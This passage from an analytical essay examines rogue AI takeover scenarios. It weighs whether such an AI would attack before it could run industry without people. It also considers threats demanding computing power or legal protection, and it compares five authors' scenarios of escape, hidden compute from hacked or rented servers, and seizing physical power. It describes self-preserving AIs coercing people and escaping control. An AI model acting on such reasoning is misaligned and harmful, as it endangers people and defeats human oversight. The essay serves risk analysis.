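The robots are the weaker part of the example. Lee's doubts about their hands and their constant need for repairs are more serious when there is no factory to fix them. Byrnes also assumes that everyone dies at once and leaves the equipment intact. A real attack would probably leave survivors who knew what had happened and could smash solar panels. For now, destroying human industry would most likely destroy a rogue AI population too, perhaps after a few years of decline. Better robots could change that conclusion long before AIs can make their own chips.

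An AI that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason not to attack until it can manage without people. This gives little protection against one that doesn't care whether it survives. In Ånestrand's scenario, 3% of rogue AIs have destructive goals, some because a curious person told them to end humanity. An AI might also misjudge how well it could cope without people. The prospect of ruin did not deter Aum Shinrikyo, whose attack led to its leader's arrest within two months and wrecked the organization.

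Threats may be more useful than attacks to a rogue AI population that wants to survive. It could demand computing power or legal protection in exchange for not causing harm. It would then reveal itself by choice, while humans still controlled the factories it needs. But to be believed, it would have to show what it could do, which would help investigators look for it.

### What the scenarios assume

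Several writers have described how a rogue AI might spread, and they make very different assumptions about hiding and production. The AI is called U3 in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, ALICE in Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, and Clippy in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* is mainly about how governments and societies change, with rogue AIs as one influence among many. The table compares these works with Ånestrand's scenario.

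| Scenario | Do people notice the escape? | Where it gets computing power | How it gains physical power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | No | Its developer's chips, as well as escaped copies | A pandemic, then surviving groups of people who rebuild industry for it | Under two years |
| Mukobi | Yes, at once | Not explained | Threats, attacks on infrastructure and demands to the US president | Days to the first demands |
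| Branwen | No | Cryptocurrency money and a billion hacked devices | Tiny self-replicating machines | Under a month |
| Hammond | Yes | Infected computers | It never does | Many years |
| Ånestrand | Yes | Rented and hacked cloud servers | Human helpers, then a negotiated settlement | Under two years |

None of the five scenarios has a rogue AI secretly building an ordinary chip factory. Branwen's AI avoids the need for one by using a technology that doesn't exist, and Clymer's AI, U3, uses people to rebuild industry after it has caused a collapse. U3 also keeps improving inside its developer's data centers, so it never needs a hidden site for a large training run. The two scenarios in which the AI stays hidden therefore provide very little evidence about whether it could hide production.

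In Ånestrand's scenario, the United States and China introduce secure chips to cut off rogue AIs' computing power and jointly develop a superintelligent AI of their own. By then, the escaped AI has built a stronger successor, but its opponent has more resources. Each side could destroy the other, so the successor accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space. The need for chips weakens it without revealing its location, which seems more realistic than forcing it to build a factory that satellites can see.

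The scenario's timing has already proved wrong. Ånestrand wrote in May 2025 that the first rogue AIs would appear in mid-2026, soon after the release of a capable open-weight model, and would number about 100,000 by that November. No public account describes any such population. Open-weight models could copy themselves between weakly defended servers by May 2026, so the lack of reports suggests that surviving, earning money and finding suitable chips are harder than copying, or that few people have tried to start a rogue population. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against a small population that stays quiet than against a large one. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 copies would need 16,000 chips, which they could rent in small lots from many providers.
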